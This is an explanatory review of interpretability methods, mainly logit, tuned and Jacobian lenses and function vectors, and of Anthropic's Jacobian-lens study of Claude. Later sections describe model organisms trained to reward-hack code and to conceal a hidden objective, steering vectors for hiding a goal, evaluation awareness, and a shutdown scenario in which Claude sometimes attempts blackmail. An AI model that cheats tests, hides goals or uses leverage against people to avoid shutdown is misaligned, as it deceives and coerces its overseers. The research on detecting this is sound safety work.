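This control is weaker than the 93% suggests. The study's version of the tuned lens can only rescale and shift each entry of the vector separately, so it could not undo even the swap in the toy model. The failure of such a limited decoder seems to rule out less than the failure of a more flexible one would, although the paper calls the restriction conservative and says it makes a failure more telling. The correction is also trained to reproduce the last layer's vector on bare prompts, where Llama rarely outputs the capital, so even a perfect correction would seldom have shown it.

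A third decoder, a small neural network trained on the correct answers, avoids that problem. It found the answer in five of the ten pairs. For capitals in Llama's base model, the right city was among its top ten predictions 39.6% of the time at layer 2, compared with 12.5% for a copy of the decoder trained on shuffled answers. Information about the capital was apparently available early in a form that the unembedding matrix doesn't decode.

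The other five pairs remained undecoded, but three of them concern colors, and the test is uninformative for them. There are so few common colors that the copy trained on shuffled answers did at least as well. The network also missed answers that were clearly present. It never decoded plurals in Gemma's base model, although the logit lens did so 80% of the time.

### An instruction to later layers

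According to the paper, a function vector works as an instruction that makes later layers look up a capital and produce the answer. The best evidence for this doesn't depend on the disputed gap.

Multiplying a task vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens' scores it directly raises. The past-tense vector steers the model with more than 90% accuracy, but its top tokens include fragments such as "deo", "aber" and "aday". In each of the six models, an average of at most 3.5% of a vector's top 50 tokens were correct outputs for its task. If the vectors pushed directly towards answers, correct outputs would have ranked higher.

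The layers where these vectors work are also consistent with their encoding an instruction rather than an answer. The capitals vector works best at around layer 6 or 7 of 32 in Llama's base model, and Todd and colleagues found that the effect of function vectors drops sharply in late layers. An answer could still be useful if it were added just before the output, but an instruction can only work if later layers carry it out.

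Some function vectors are partly readable, though. In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues found that the capitals vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid", while the antonym vector gives words like "negate" and "counterpart". The vector for translating English into French gives nonsense. To see whether the readable words do the work, they built new vectors that matched only the top 100 words of each original:

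| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 words |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 83.2% | 58.1% |
| Singular to plural | 47.0% | 23.3% |
| Antonyms | 48.2% | 4.8% |
| English to French | 44.7% | 4.8% |

Pushing the model towards city names gives it much of what it needs to name a capital, because the country in the prompt can determine which city. Pushing it towards words about opposition barely helps it produce antonyms, so the part of the antonym vector that specifies the operation must be mostly something other than a push towards those words.

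Billa's main result was that, over 24 pairs of possible answers, the lens's accuracy at its best layer predicted how well steering would work, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. This is compatible with task vectors that steer but cannot be read, because Billa's vectors each represent a particular word. Billa made them by subtracting the average activation for other answers from the average for one chosen answer. If such a vector raises the word's logit directly, the lens will tend to show the word and steering will tend to produce it. The lens therefore seems to predict steering well for vectors that represent an answer but poorly for vectors that trigger a computation.

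### Vectors for fine-tuned behaviours

All the function vectors in these studies come from examples in a prompt. Fine-tuning changes the weights, and could store a behaviour differently. The results show that an unreadable direction can steer a model, but they don't show that fine-tuned behaviours usually work this way.

The closest evidence on fine-tuning concerns backtracking, when a reasoning model stops to reconsider, often writing "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on reasoning. They ran the original Llama on the fine-tuned model's written reasoning and averaged its activations from roughly 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the overall average to get a steering vector.

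Adding this vector at layer 10 of 32 made the fine-tuned model backtrack much more often but caused no backtracking in the original model, even though the vector came from the original model's activations. The logit lens shows no notable push towards "wait" or "but" in the vector. Ward and colleagues tried all 32 layers and found that the lens does decode vectors from later layers into such words, but those vectors steer less well.

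Fine-tuning apparently taught the model to respond differently to a direction it already had. Comparing activations before and after training could miss this, since the direction may not change much. However, the study covers only one fine-tuned model. The direction is also often active when no backtracking follows, so it can only be part of the mechanism.

Other vectors tied to reasoning are easier to read. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) trained a vector for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on school mathematics problems, without changing the original weights. Another language model then sorted each vector's top 50 tokens into themes. It found words about checking steps at layer 17, which fits the task, but programming terms at layer 2. A model asked to find themes will tend to find some, so these readings need a causal test.

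*Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that a vector trained at the last layer raises the probability of opening words such as "To" and "Step". Simply starting the answer with these words recovered about three quarters of the vector's improvement in accuracy, so in this case the logit lens had shown most of what the vector did.

Reading a steering vector for concealment may show that a model is hiding something without showing what it is. *Selective Disclosure of Hidden Directives in Reasoning Models* (2026) examined steering vectors for hiding a goal given in the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before a conversation. From about layer 30 onwards, the vectors read as "system", "instructions" and Chinese words for "strictly follow", none of which reveals the goal. Earlier layers gave nothing coherent. These vectors also come from prompts, so they don't show how a model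 fine-tuned to keep a secret would hide it.

### Reading a vector by its effects

If a vector matters because of what later layers do with it, a better lens should include those layers. Lee, Bang and colleagues (2026), in *Query Lens*, do this for the features of sparse autoencoders. They separate a feature's direct effect, which passes straight to the output, from its indirect effects through later attention and MLP blocks. The score for each token is

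score = W_U (I + J_L) … (I + J_(ℓ+1)) v

Here v is the feature's vector, and J_k describes how layer k's update responds to a small change in the layer's input. I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Keeping only the I in every bracket gives W_U v, the ordinary logit lens without normalisation.

In the three-word toy model, the logit lens gives every word a logit of 0 for a feature that writes (0, 0, 4). If a later layer adds (−0.25, 0.25, 0) for each unit of the third coordinate, the feature's total effect is (−1, 1, 4). The logits are then −2 for "gold", 0 for "silver" and 2 for "the", so the method correctly shows a push towards "the". But the method relies on small changes. If the later layer is instead a switch that turns on when the coordinate passes 2, a small change around 4 doesn't alter the layer's output, so the method misses the layer's effect.

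One feature in the first layer of GPT-2 Small shows the benefit. The logit lens gives tokens such as "resil" and "soDeliveryDate", while *Query Lens* gives "forestry", "deforestation" and "zoo". To test such readings, the group steered with each feature and listed the 25 tokens that rose most in the model's predictions. They then counted how many of these each method had among its own top 25:

| Model | Logit lens | Query Lens |
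|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 12.6% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 270M | 6.1% | 10.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 8.3% | 9.4% |

The improvement is consistent but small, and both methods miss most of the words that steering promotes. The gain is larger for features further from the output, where more layers can act on them. A second version of the method works backwards to the input to find words that activate a feature. In GPT-2 Small it identified 39% of them, compared with 12% for the better of two logit-lens versions.

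The group did not test function vectors or fine-tuned behaviours, though the formula can be applied to any vector. A function vector for capitals would make a good test. The J matrices depend on the input text, so if the instruction account is right, the same vector might decode to "Paris" on a prompt about France and "Tokyo" on one about Japan.

*iLens* (2026) runs a single activation through the real remaining layers before decoding it, which avoids the small-change approximation. To isolate that activation, it stops each position from attending to any other. Running the real layers could reveal the effect of a switch like the one in the toy model. But stopping attention between positions would block any instruction that works by making later layers fetch information from elsewhere in the prompt, such as the name of the country.

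## Claude and the Jacobian lens

In *Query Lens*, the matrices that stand for the later layers depend on the text. The Jacobian lens instead averages over many texts to get one fixed matrix for each layer. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and tested it mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also applied it to two models that researchers had earlier trained to misbehave. In one model, the Jacobian lens showed words related to the model's hidden objective where the logit lens showed none.

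### Averaging over a thousand texts

The vector after the last layer L is h_ℓ plus all the later updates. A tiny change in h_ℓ therefore changes the final vector by the same amount, plus any changes it causes in the later updates. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives this total change. Its entry in row i and column j is the change in the i-th number of the final vector per unit change in the j-th number of h_ℓ. If the later updates did not respond to the change in h_ℓ, the Jacobian would be the identity matrix I.

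A change at one position can also affect later positions, because attention passes information forward. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average the Jacobian over every starting position t, every position t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_(L,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)

They then multiply an activation by this average before the usual output step:

reading_ℓ = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

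The Jacobian lens becomes the logit lens when J_ℓ is the identity matrix. For Sonnet 4.5, the researchers measured the effect on the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes added noise. Ten texts were enough for the Jacobian lens to beat both the logit lens and the tuned lens in their tests.

The three-word toy model shows what the averaged Jacobian captures. In the version where the middle layer stores its first two coordinates in swapped order, a later layer swaps them back in every text, so J_ℓ is a matrix that swaps them. The Jacobian lens turns (0.5, 1.5, 4) into (1.5, 0.5, 4) and gives "gold", where the logit lens wrongly gave "the". In the original version, a later layer adds (−1, 1, 0) to every vector. This update doesn't depend on the middle layer's vector, so it adds nothing to the Jacobian, and J_ℓ is the identity matrix I. The Jacobian lens therefore still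 gives "gold", unlike the tuned lens.

Averaging can also hide a coordinate's effects. If raising the third coordinate favours "gold" in half of all texts and "the" in the other half, the two effects cancel and the lens doesn't show the coordinate. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) therefore uses the magnitude of features and their coherence over time and across contexts to predict which ones the lens picks out. Like *Query Lens*, the method relies on small changes, so it misses a switch that is already fully on.

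### From 38% to 92% depth

Gurnee and colleagues sampled 25 evenly spaced layers and numbered them by depth, from 0 to 100. The readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5. They become coherent at about 38% depth and stay coherent until about 92%. Between those depths, the top words tend to stay the same from one position to the next, and they often name a topic or an intermediate result.

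In the last few layers, the readings switch to the model's next token. For example, the researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At the fragment "ook" inside "crookedly", the top word was "orange" over a range of layers, then "edly", the next fragment, in the final layers.

The researchers set the band's limits using several statistics calculated at every sampled depth, so they did not choose the band to suit a particular behaviour. They concede that they set the upper limit somewhat in hindsight. Most of the statistics depend on the lens, so the noise before 38% depth could mean that the lens fails there, not that the layers hold nothing readable.

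One test avoids this problem because it measures activations without the lens. The researchers took sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit" and ended them with a blend of the input vectors for two countries. In early layers, the activation shifted gradually as they changed the proportions of the blend. From about 38% depth, the activation stayed close to what one of the two countries would have produced, then switched abruptly to what the other would have produced. This shows that something in the model changes at that depth, but not what the earlier layers contain.

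The band may look different in other models. Anthropic asked Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, to review the paper. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda reports repeating parts of the work on Qwen 3.6 27B, where the middle band seemed to be two or three overlapping bands with less distinct boundaries.

### Swapping one concept for another

At each layer, every token has a lens vector, which is its row in the matrix W_U J_ℓ. This is the direction that, averaged over texts, most raises the token's logit. To swap two concepts, the researchers measure how much of the residual stream lies along each of their lens vectors and exchange the two amounts:

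h′ = h + V(swap(c) − c)

V holds the two lens vectors and c holds the two amounts. If the amounts are 3 for "soccer" and 1 for "rugby", the swap changes them to 1 and 3 and leaves the rest of the vector alone.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The lens showed "Soccer" just before the model gave that answer. Replacing the lens vector for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby" changed the answer to "Rugby". This is not very surprising, because a lens vector is by definition a direction that makes the model more likely to output its word.

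A second version of the test asked whether other directions for the same concept would work as well. The researchers obtained a vector for each concept without the lens. They recorded the activation just before the model's reply to a request to talk about the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. Next they approximated this vector as a sum of 16 lens vectors with positive weights. This readable part held only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance. They repeated the swap with each part and counted how often the new item entered the model's top five outputs:

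| What they swapped | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The two lens vectors | 88% |
| Readable part of the concept vector | 59% |
| The remaining 93% or so | 5% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the readable part's effect, because the researchers scaled every change to the same size. The readable part has 6.5% of the variance, so it is only about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and the scaling stretched it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. Another control supports their conclusion without relying on this scaling. When they swapped the remainder but held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values, the swap's success rate fell from 5% to zero. The remainder's small effect apparently came from later layers writing the concept back into readable form.

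The lens vectors also affect steps that the model never states. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the lens shows "spider" before it answers. Swapping the "spider" vector for the "ant" vector changes the answer to "6". On 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

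To check whether the vector for "spider" simply contains some of the vector for "8", the researchers also swapped the answers directly. Swapping the intermediate step took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before working out the number. On Qwen, however, Nanda found that swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate step. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and used pairs such as France and Paris, whose vectors may be closely related.

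Success also varied greatly by type of concept. In another test, the researchers swapped an item in the prompt, such as France for China, and checked whether the model then gave the right capital, language or continent. This worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries but in none of 48 with number words. Swaps tended to fail when the original word was only weakly present in the reading.

### Words that appear but have no effect

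A word in the reading doesn't always influence the model's behaviour. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages that never named the language they were written in, then replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activations at the question. This changed the model's answer from García Márquez to Victor Hugo when it was asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, but the model still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. The language's name appeared about equally often in the readings for both tasks.

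The model can also use information that the lens does not show. When it continued a text whose lines had a fixed width, it broke its lines in about the right place, although no numbers appeared in the readings. When the researchers asked the model how long a line was, numbers did appear, and swapping them changed the answer. The researchers infer that routine processing can bypass the lens vectors, and warn that a misaligned behaviour might do so too if training has reinforced it enough.

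Another of their experiments is directly relevant to concealment. They wrote prompts that implied a concept without naming it, such as France through croissants and the Louvre, then asked the model to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector between 38% and 54% depth barely affected the model's ability to name France. But when the task was to avoid France, removing it made the model answer "France" about five times as often, so in this case the model needed the readable word in the earlier layers to avoid saying it. Removing the vector between 75% and 92% depth made "France" less likely in both tasks.

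### A model that learned to cheat at coding

The first of the two misaligned models comes from work by MacDiarmid and colleagues on reward hacking (earning a high score by cheating instead of doing the task). Its training had three stages, and Gurnee and colleagues compared the model after each stage with a baseline that had only ordinary supervised training. They used 40 coding requests, of which half asked for a function for the user's own system and half showed a test and asked for code that would pass it.

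They read the lens at the start of the reply and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick", "fraud", "secretly" and "hidden" entered its top ten, summed over the band from 38% to 92% depth. The signal was strongest when they made the reply begin with the word "I":

| Version of the model | Deception words at "I" |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Almost none |
| After training on invented documents about coding hacks | Already substantial |
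| After being rewarded on coding tasks, where it learned to cheat | Higher |
| After safety training, which only partly removed the misalignment | Lower, but still present |

For instance, one prompt asked for a function to check credit card numbers and mentioned no tests. Between 62% and 75% depth, the baseline's readings included "code", "request" and "prompt". The other three versions gave "fake", "secretly", "fraud", "trick", "hidden" and "deliberately".

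The second row of the table makes these words hard to interpret. They appeared when the model had only read about cheating and had not yet been rewarded for it, so they may reflect the subject of the documents at least as much as an intention to deceive. Petrowitsch and colleagues addressed this ambiguity by training harmless control models on the same prompts, but the coding study has no such control. However, the signal grew when the model learned to cheat and shrank with safety training, so it followed the behaviour to some extent.

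The signal also appeared only on coding prompts. This matches the behaviour, but it means that an auditor would need to ask about code to find the signal. Nanda was not particularly impressed by this case, arguing that broad misalignment probably has a prominent direction that many methods could find.

### A model that pleases its graders

The second model's secret was more specific. Marks and colleagues trained it to believe that reward models have certain biases, such as favouring recipes that contain chocolate, to cater to these biases, and to conceal that it was doing so. The Llama model with 52 false beliefs, examined in *Diff Mining*, has a similar kind of secret.

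Gurnee and colleagues looked for "reward" and "bias" among the top 25 words at the start of the reply, again across the whole band. They used neutral prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?", prompts that invite a trained quirk, such as a request for a banana bread recipe, and questions about the model itself. The two words appeared consistently with all three kinds, most often when the prompt invited a quirk. Neither word appeared on any prompt in a baseline without the hidden objective. The logit lens showed neither word when applied to the misaligned model at the same positions.

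This is a clear advantage for the Jacobian lens on a fine-tuned secret, but Gurnee and colleagues knew what to look for. An auditor who didn't would have had to notice "reward" and "bias" among the top words, most of which were ordinary for the start of a chatbot's reply, such as "ai", "chat" and "assistant".

Nanda was very impressed that the lens could bring up such unexpected words, because finding this objective had taken teams of researchers considerable effort. Nanda also cautioned that training a model organism can make a model represent its training topic all the time. The appearance of "reward" on an arithmetic question fits that concern and resembles the constant shift that Minder and colleagues found in narrowly trained models. Jacobian lens scores also varied widely with the training method in the small models of *The Model Organism Lottery*.

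The researchers did not test whether removing the words stopped the misbehaviour in either misaligned model. The readings therefore show that something related to the training is readable in the band, but not that the model uses it.

### Removing the suspicion of a test

Gurnee and colleagues ran a causal test of this kind on Sonnet 4.5 itself. In a well-known test scenario, the model works as an email assistant and reads emails showing that an executive who plans to shut it down is having an affair. As the model read the emails, the lens showed "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". They removed the lens vectors for "fake", "fictional" and some related words throughout the band, then generated 180 responses.

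Without the intervention, 71% of the model's responses stated that the scenario was a test, and none attempted blackmail. With the intervention, 3% mentioned a test and 13 responses (7%) attempted blackmail.

Nanda objects that removing the vectors may only stop the model from writing words like "fake" in its reasoning, and that the model may then act differently just because it hasn't written down that the scenario is a test. But in about 52 of the original responses the model did not mention a test, and none of these contained blackmail. At the rate seen after the intervention, one would expect about four. So failing to mention the test probably doesn't explain the whole effect, and Nanda also expects that some of it is real.

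The lens gives mixed results when it is used only to read whether a model suspects a test. Gurnee and colleagues scored transcripts of Opus 4.6 by how strongly the lens showed "fictional" and "simulation". They compared this score with the output of a natural language autoencoder, a system trained to describe activations in sentences. The score separated the positions the autoencoder had flagged from the rest with an AUROC of 0.853.

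*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports a much weaker result for a model trained to have this kind of unspoken awareness. It took its layers from Anthropic's 38–92% band rather than choosing them to improve the result. With a word list from Anthropic's paper, the median AUROC was 0.531, barely above chance. A longer list raised it to 0.717. The lens's performance as a detector evidently depends a good deal on which words are counted.

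### What chat training changed

Claude models go through extensive training after they have learned to predict text, and this changes what the lens shows while a model is reading. Gurnee and colleagues compared a finished model with its base model. In one prompt, the user says they took either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol and that all their pain is gone. At the word "is", 58% of the way through the layers, the base model's readings were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. The finished model's readings were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the normal dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the overdose.

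The finished model had thus begun to assess the danger before the end of the user's message. In the group's other examples, the base model usually showed such reactions only once the reply began, even though the two models gave similar answers. Each set had only seven to ten prompts, and the researchers chose which words to look for. Still, the comparison suggests that the user's message is a good place to look for how a chat model assesses a request.

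The finished model also showed signs of disagreeing with its own words. The researchers first established which of two outcomes the model preferred, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food, then started its reply with the other choice. Right after that choice, "BUT" appeared strongly in readings from the finished model's middle layers and much more weakly in the base model's. In 88% of cases, the finished model still went on to argue for the choice it had been given, without stating an objection.

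### Training reflections that the model never writes

An experiment on Claude Haiku 4.5 provides the strongest evidence that fine-tuning can put readable words into a model and that the model then uses them. The researchers reasoned that if a model's internal reasoning uses words it might output, training it to give certain answers when asked should change its behaviour even when nobody asks.

Researchers had the model work on 10,000 tasks and interrupted it partway through each one. They then added a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" and trained the model to answer with a short reflection on ethical principles. They trained it only on the reflection, not on the work before it, and never asked for a reflection in the tests that followed.

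One test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had invented one. The model had to summarise the agent's progress, and a grader scored the summary's dishonesty from 0 to 1. The other test used 100 role-play scenarios with hidden instructions to deceive the user, such as by overstating legal risks to earn higher fees. Training made the model more honest in both tests, and words such as "ethical", "honestly" and "truth" became more common in the lens's readings of the model.

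The researchers then removed the lens vectors of the ethical words that had increased most, 176 for one test and 63 for the other, throughout the band:

| Dishonesty score | Original model | After reflection training |
|---|---|---|
| Invented bugs | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Invented bugs, words removed | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Hidden instructions | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| Hidden instructions, words removed | 0.48 | 0.23 |

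In the first test, the trained model's advantage shrank from 0.18 to 0.03, so nearly all of the improvement depended on these words. In the second, it shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25, because removing the words made the original model more deceptive too. Most of that improvement must depend on something else, perhaps other words or directions that the lens cannot show.

Nanda's objection to the blackmail experiment applies here too, since removing the vector for "honestly" may also make the model less likely to write the word. The original model's score on invented bugs didn't change, so the intervention at least doesn't make every model more dishonest. The researchers removed the words from the whole band at once, so the experiment doesn't show which layers mattered.

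### Three lenses on unspoken steps

Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required an intermediate step that appeared in neither the question nor the answer, such as the planned rhyme of a poem or the result of the first operation in a sum. They checked how high each lens ranked this step at any layer. The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets, though it only narrowly beat the logit lens on two of them. The tuned lens came last.

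The Jacobian, logit and tuned lenses gave different results on a prompt whose answer, "red", depends on identifying the planet Mars. The Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens also gave "Mars" and "red" in the later layers, but before 58% depth it produced fragments such as "vah" and "valea". The tuned lens gave "red" from 38% depth onwards. Gurnee and colleagues found that the logit lens captures much of the same content as the Jacobian lens, but less reliably, and they call the logit lens very useful in practice. They found no use for the tuned lens beyond what the other two offer.

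Swapping concepts along the Jacobian lens's vectors also changed the models' answers much more often than swapping them along the other two lenses' vectors. The tuned lens was best at predicting the model's next token, which it is trained to do, and the Jacobian lens was worst.

Nanda explains the contrast as one between correlation and effect. The tuned lens learns to predict what the last layer will contain when an earlier layer contains "Mars", including anything later layers compute from it. The Jacobian measures only the effect of making "Mars" slightly stronger, and that change is too small to set off further steps.

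The two approaches are mathematically related. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, averaging a function's slope would give the same result as fitting the best linear prediction. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026) uses a relation of this kind to connect the Jacobian lens to the optimal linear readout, and works out how non-Gaussian activations and nonlinear layers make the two differ.

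Tests on smaller models mostly show that the Jacobian lens works at somewhat earlier layers than the logit lens. *J-Space* (2026) gives an example from Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. On a prompt about the animal that spins webs, "spiders" appeared at layer 21 with the Jacobian lens, while "spider" appeared only after layer 26 with the logit lens. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), the Jacobian lens found the true answer among its top ten words on 25 prompts where Minerva-7B did not state it, and the logit lens found it on 21. On the four prompts the logit lens missed, it ranked the true answer between 17th and 21st, while the Jacobian lens ranked it 8th or 9th, so the difference depends partly on the choice of a top-ten cutoff.

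### The replications on GPT-2 and Qwen

An amateur replication on GPT-2 Small and Medium got the opposite result. Its main measure was how high each lens ranked the model's own next token. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. Using more texts did not help.

This conflicts with Anthropic's results less than it seems, because the Jacobian lens also came last on next-token prediction in Sonnet 4.5. The replication did not test unspoken steps, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. But the Jacobian lens was also worse at predicting the tokens up to five positions ahead, which is harder to dismiss because it takes account of later positions and the logit lens does not. The Jacobian lens may be of little use in models this small.

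Nanda's group tested Qwen 3.6 27B and reproduced the results on multilingual prompts and on recognising misspelled words. They found a weak effect when swapping an item that the model was about to name. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed, which Nanda attributes to either experimental error or a less capable model. Nanda is still convinced that models store intermediate results in directions that the lens can partly read, and expects the lens to be a good source of hypotheses for audits, but with many false positives.

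### Concepts longer than one token

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens can only rank single tokens, a limitation Barez and colleagues also stress. In the email scenario, the idea of blackmail appeared only as the fragment "black".

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions. The first covers about 12,700 common words of any length. For each word, another copy of Claude wrote passages that lead up to the word without using it, and the researchers averaged the model's activations at the end of these passages. The average, after a statistical correction, is the word's vector. This method showed "blackmail" as a whole word. It also found unspoken steps about equally well whether their names were one token long or four, while the Jacobian lens got much worse as names became longer. But like the tuned lens, it sometimes shows the answer instead of the steps before it.

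The second extension trains two additional models to describe an activation in short phrases. In the same email scenario, its output for Haiku 4.5 included "personal leverage over him". This method takes far more compute than the Jacobian lens, which needs only one matrix for each layer.

The ideas a lens can show also depend on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean". Nanda found that this token and three similar ones appeared in Jacobian lens readings when Qwen processed ambiguous sentences, such as puns or the first line of a poem. Steering against them made the model miss the joke more often. If Claude represents the same idea but has no single token for it, the lens could show it only in pieces.
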